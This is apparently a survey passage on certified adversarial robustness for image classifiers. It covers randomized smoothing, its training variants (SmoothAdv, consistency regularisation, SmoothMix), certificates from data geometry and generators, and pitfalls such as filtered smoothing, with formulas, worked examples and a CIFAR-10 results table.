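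They also derive lower bounds on accuracy under such attacks, and computing these bounds takes much less time than running AutoAttack. They call the bounds certified, but the bounds are accurate only to first order. The neglected error could matter at a fixed budget such as 8/255, so the bounds are a weaker guarantee than the one Sinha and colleagues prove for smooth losses.

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses these attacks to fine-tune networks that are already robust. The projection step is harder in practice than in PGD training. How far an image may move depends on how much of the shared budget the others use, so the step needs information about images outside the current batch.

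## Can the structure of the data help to certify individual predictions?

A per-input certificate, unlike the distributional certificate of Sinha and colleagues, concerns a single image. It consists of a radius R and a proof that the classifier predicts the same class for every input within R of that image. That class may be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

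### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g that comes with such certificates. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common class:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big(f(x+\delta)=c\big),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that the prediction of g cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

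$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here p_A is the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p_B is the probability that it assigns one to the second most common class. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the top class has probability 0.9 and the runner-up has the remaining 0.1. The ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If a perturbation changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, its ℓ2 length is √3072, or about 55, times that amount. The certificate therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 2.9/255, compared with the usual 8/255.

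The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with p_A. For two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. If the attacker moves the image by a distance s, the probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). In the example, it falls from 0.9 to 0.61 after a move of 0.5 and to one half after a move of 0.64. Since such a classifier could exist, the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

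Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates them by sampling. The CIFAR-10 experiments described below use 100,000 noisy copies per image and allow a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if the network assigns every copy to the same class, the lower confidence bound on p_A is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

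More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image is typically about 28 long, over 40 times the radius in the example. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 using a model with 67% clean accuracy, and 12% at radius 3 using a model with 44% clean accuracy.

The main alternative is interval-based certified training, which certifies the network itself instead of a smoothed version. Layer by layer, it computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value that hold for every input in the ball, and it trains the network so that the correct class scores highest even in the worst case these bounds allow. The bounds can be loose because they ignore how the units' values depend on each other. If two units are always equal and range from 0.4 to 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic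 only places it between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors grow through the layers. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no certificate of this kind that was feasible for a network large enough for ImageNet.

### Training a classifier to be smoothed

The radius formula holds for any classifier f, but the radius is large only if f classifies noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images. Later training methods use ideas from adversarial training, VAT and mixup.

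SmoothAdv, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attacks the smoothed classifier during training. Let F_y be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The attack solves

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x'+\delta_i)\Big).$$

Each update draws one to eight noise samples δᵢ, runs PGD with the same samples at every step, and then trains on the noisy copies of the attacked image.

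The attack has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose that under one perturbation the correct class has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 on two noisy copies, and under another it has 0.4 on both. The second perturbation damages the smoothed prediction more, because it lowers the average probability to 0.40 rather than 0.45. An attack that averages the two losses would select the first, because the loss on the one very wrong copy dominates the average. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack of that kind and found it ineffective.

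With the best model chosen for each radius, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1. Adding semi-supervised learning raised these to 63% and 40%. Ordinary adversarial training of f gave noticeably worse certificates than SmoothAdv because it does not prepare the network for the noise.

Jeong and Shin (2020) avoid the attack altogether in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. They add a penalty for predictions that vary with the noise. If F̂(x) is the average prediction over the noisy copies, the penalty is

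$$\mathbb E_\delta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\delta)\big)+H\big(\hat F(x)\big),$$

where H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The first term closely resembles VAT's penalty, but it compares the average noisy prediction with each noisy one, without searching for a worst perturbation. Random directions worked poorly in VAT's experiments, but they suit smoothing because its certificate depends on how often f is right under random noise.

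A model can make its predictions consistent by giving every class a similar probability, and the entropy term discourages this. When Jeong and Shin left the term out, they often saw predictions close to uniform at high penalty weights. Uesato and colleagues had seen a similar collapse with VAT's penalty. Two noisy copies per image are enough, so training took 8.7 hours, compared with 23.1 for SmoothAdv.

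*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) addresses another problem. As an attack moves an image away from its original position, the smoothed classifier often becomes more confident in a wrong class than it was in the correct one. At a distance of 5, the highest wrong class had an average probability of 82%, while the correct class averaged 66% on the clean images. These regions of confident error can reduce the original image's certified radius.

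SmoothMix therefore attacks the smoothed classifier without a fixed norm limit to get a distant image x̃, then trains on mixtures:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=(1-s)\,x+s\,\tilde x,\qquad y_{\text{mix}}=(1-s)\,\hat F(x)+\frac{s}{C}\mathbf 1.$$

C is the number of classes and 𝟏 is a list of ones, so the target moves towards equal probabilities as the image moves towards x̃. The mixing weight s stays below one half because x̃ sometimes still shows the original class. SmoothMix mixes an image with its own attacked version, rather than with another training image as in ordinary mixup.

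The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The SmoothMix rows come from Jeong and colleagues, and the rest come from Jeong and Shin. Both papers used the same network design and certification procedure. The last column is the average certified radius over all test images, where misclassified images count as zero.

| Training | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.75 | Average radius |
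|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 3.9% | 0.525 |
| SmoothAdv | 64.4% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 14.0% | 0.689 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 24.0% | 0.717 |
| Consistency, weight 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 16.1% | 0.725 |
| Consistency, weight 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 21.0% | 0.737 |
| SmoothMix | 65.0% | 49.2% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 0.715 |
| SmoothMix with one-step attack | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 19.8% | 0.737 |

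All three methods clearly improve on training with noise alone, but their ranking depends on the radius and tuning. Jeong and colleagues report that SmoothMix raised the best average radius from 0.720 to 0.737. Consistency regularisation had already reached 0.737 with a weight of 20, so this improvement may come from the choice of baseline. None of the three methods uses relations between different training images.

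### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same budget

An ℓ2 certificate also covers an ℓ∞ cube if the certified ball contains the cube. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, this requires a radius of 1.74. The best SmoothAdv models certified 25% of test images at radius 1.75 and therefore also against every ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255. The best empirical accuracy at that budget is 73.71%, achieved by Bartoldson and colleagues.

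The certified figure is from 2019, and the certificate covers a ball far larger than the cube of ℓ∞ perturbations inside it. Current methods that bound ℓ∞ perturbations directly probably do better. The two figures also describe different models, so the 49-point gap doesn't measure how loose the certificate is.

### Certificates from concentrated data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated. Suppose a classifier has an error of at most δ when an attacker may move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. They prove that at least one class then has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set S with

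$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\varepsilon},$$

where n is the input dimension and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

A robustly classified point must be at least ε from the edge of its class region, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its edge. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

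Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same small set. If the sets are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, though the theorem does not provide a way to learn one. This result is similar to the separation result of Yang and colleagues, but it allows some overlap between classes.

For a special case, they do construct a classifier with a certificate. They assume that each class lies close to a linear subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. The classifier compares an image x with the training images sᵢ as follows:

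1. Multiply x by a constant λ.
2. Find the closest point d to λx that satisfies |sᵢᵀd| ≤ 1 for every training image.
3. Select the training images for which this limit is reached exactly, and predict the majority label among them.

The allowed points d form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The selected training images determine which face d lies on, and the prediction is the same for every input whose closest point lies on that face.

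For example, the two training images might be (1, 0) from class 1 and (0, 1) from class 2, with λ = 2. The polytope is then the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Multiplying the image x = (0.9, 0.2) by λ gives (1.8, 0.4), whose closest point in the square is (1, 0.4). Only the first training image reaches its limit, so the prediction is class 1. The prediction is the same for every input whose first coordinate is above 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. The first coordinate of x can therefore increase indefinitely without changing the prediction, but raising the second by 0.3 brings x to the edge of the region.

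In this method, relations between training images directly determine the certified region. The proof that the prediction stays constant there uses only the geometry of the polytope, so it holds even if the data do not lie near linear subspaces. The linear-subspace assumption is meant to make the prediction accurate. If the assumption fails, the certificate may guarantee a wrong label over a large region.

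On MNIST, with every image scaled to length 1, Pal, Sulam and Vidal attacked a smoothed network but kept the attacked images inside the regions that their own method certifies. The network's accuracy fell below 10% when perturbations could be as large as about 0.4, while their classifier still recovered the true class for many images. This test favours their method, because no attack inside those regions can change its prediction. They also found perturbations that smoothing certifies and their method does not, so the two certificates complement each other. They say that real datasets may not have the subspace structure and leave curved manifolds to future work.

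### Fitting the noise or the region to the data

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) combines smoothing with a simple linear estimate of the manifold. The method keeps only the directions in which the training images vary most, 450 of them for CIFAR-10, and adds noise within that space. If the columns of U are these directions and R is the radius certified there, the certificate covers

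$$\{\delta:\ \|U^{\top}\delta\|_2\le R\}.$$

This region is a cylinder. Perturbations in the 2,622 discarded directions can be of any size because the projection removes them before classification.

Ordinary networks are vulnerable to attacks along these low-variance directions. Pfrommer and colleagues used only these directions to attack a network trained with noise, and the attack succeeded about as often as ordinary PGD when its ℓ∞ budget was roughly four times as large. Their method blocks such attacks entirely if it discards those directions. Its clean accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing.

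The reported certified regions have a median volume about 10¹²⁰² times that from ordinary smoothing. In 3,072 dimensions, multiplying a ball's radius by about 2.5 would increase its volume by the same factor. The largest ball inside the cylinder still has radius R, which was similar to the radius from ordinary smoothing. The guarantee against an attacker who can choose any direction within an ℓ2 budget is therefore about the same as with ordinary smoothing.

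The certificate is valid for any perpendicular directions, whether or not they describe the data. With badly chosen directions, the model would ignore differences that matter, and the certificate would guarantee the same label for images that should have different ones. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) also adds noise only within a low-dimensional subspace, to permit a higher noise level.

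Another idea is to discard noisy copies that fall outside a set of acceptable inputs. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) warn in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that this can invalidate the usual radius. If one copy in ten is kept and 90% of the kept copies get the same label, the probability that a copy is kept and gets that label is only 0.09. The proof must use this smaller probability, because the share of copies kept can change as the attacker alters the image.

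Their simplest counterexample has a one-dimensional input and noise with σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1 or above 1, and each value is labeled by its sign. For an input of −0.1, about 58% of the values it keeps are negative, and putting this share into the radius formula gives 0.19. But the prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

The usual formula still holds if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A set that closely follows several curved, separate manifolds is not convex, so Khilji and colleagues give other certificates, including one that counts discarded copies in the total.

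They tested a published CIFAR-10 model that keeps only noisy copies classified with over 90% confidence. At radius 0.5, the invalid formula gave 60.1% certified accuracy, the corrected one 32.0%, and smoothing without a filter 39.2%. Among 128 selected images, they confirmed 12 label changes inside the supposedly certified radius. Unfiltered smoothing also did best in their other image experiment, which used a nonconvex filter with a valid certificate, so filtering did not improve certified accuracy in either test.

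Adjusting the noise level to each image requires similar care, because the original proof relies on neighbouring inputs having the same noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a separate estimator of the noise variance. Training it took 2.5 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and about 500 for ImageNet.

### Certificates for changes made by a generator

Generative models make it possible to certify predictions against changes such as a new pose or different lighting. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) adds the smoothing noise to the generator's latent code instead of the image. The radius formula then applies to the generator and classifier combined, and guarantees the same label for every image decoded from a code within distance R of the original code.

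*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) instead checks all the images generated along a line segment between two latent codes. It either proves that the classifier is correct on the whole segment or bounds the probability that the classifier is correct at a random point on it. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) first adjusts the generator so that separate directions in the latent space change separate features. It then represents one kind of change as a segment, which existing certification methods can process.

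These guarantees assume that the generator can produce the changes that will occur. The certificate does not cover a real photograph in a new pose if it differs slightly from the decoded image, or an attack that adds a small pixel pattern outside the generator's range. A certified segment may also cross into another class, and then the guaranteed label is wrong for part of it.

### Could a VAT or feature-scattering model be certified?

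Neither VAT nor feature scattering provides a certificate. Their gradient searches can miss the worst perturbation, and feature scattering does not search for the highest classification loss. Both methods penalise the model only around training images, but a per-input certificate needs an upper bound for the new image.

Smoothing could still certify either model after training. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing works with any classifier without modification. The certificate would apply to the smoothed version, not the original network, and the radii would probably be small. Feature scattering on CIFAR-10 trains with perturbations whose ℓ2 length is at most 1.74, while smoothing noise typically has a length of about 14 even at σ = 0.25. Salman and colleagues' result for ordinary adversarial training also suggests that the certificates would be weak unless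 the model trains on noisy images too.

A better approach might be to apply feature scattering to the smoothed classifier, using predictions averaged over noise, as SmoothAdv does with PGD. Gradient masking could still weaken the training attack, but it could not inflate certified accuracy, because certification counts predictions under random noise and uses no gradients. Comparing the certified accuracy of the identity and transport matching variants trained this way would test whether linking the images in a batch helps smoothed models, without relying on a strong attack to measure robustness.
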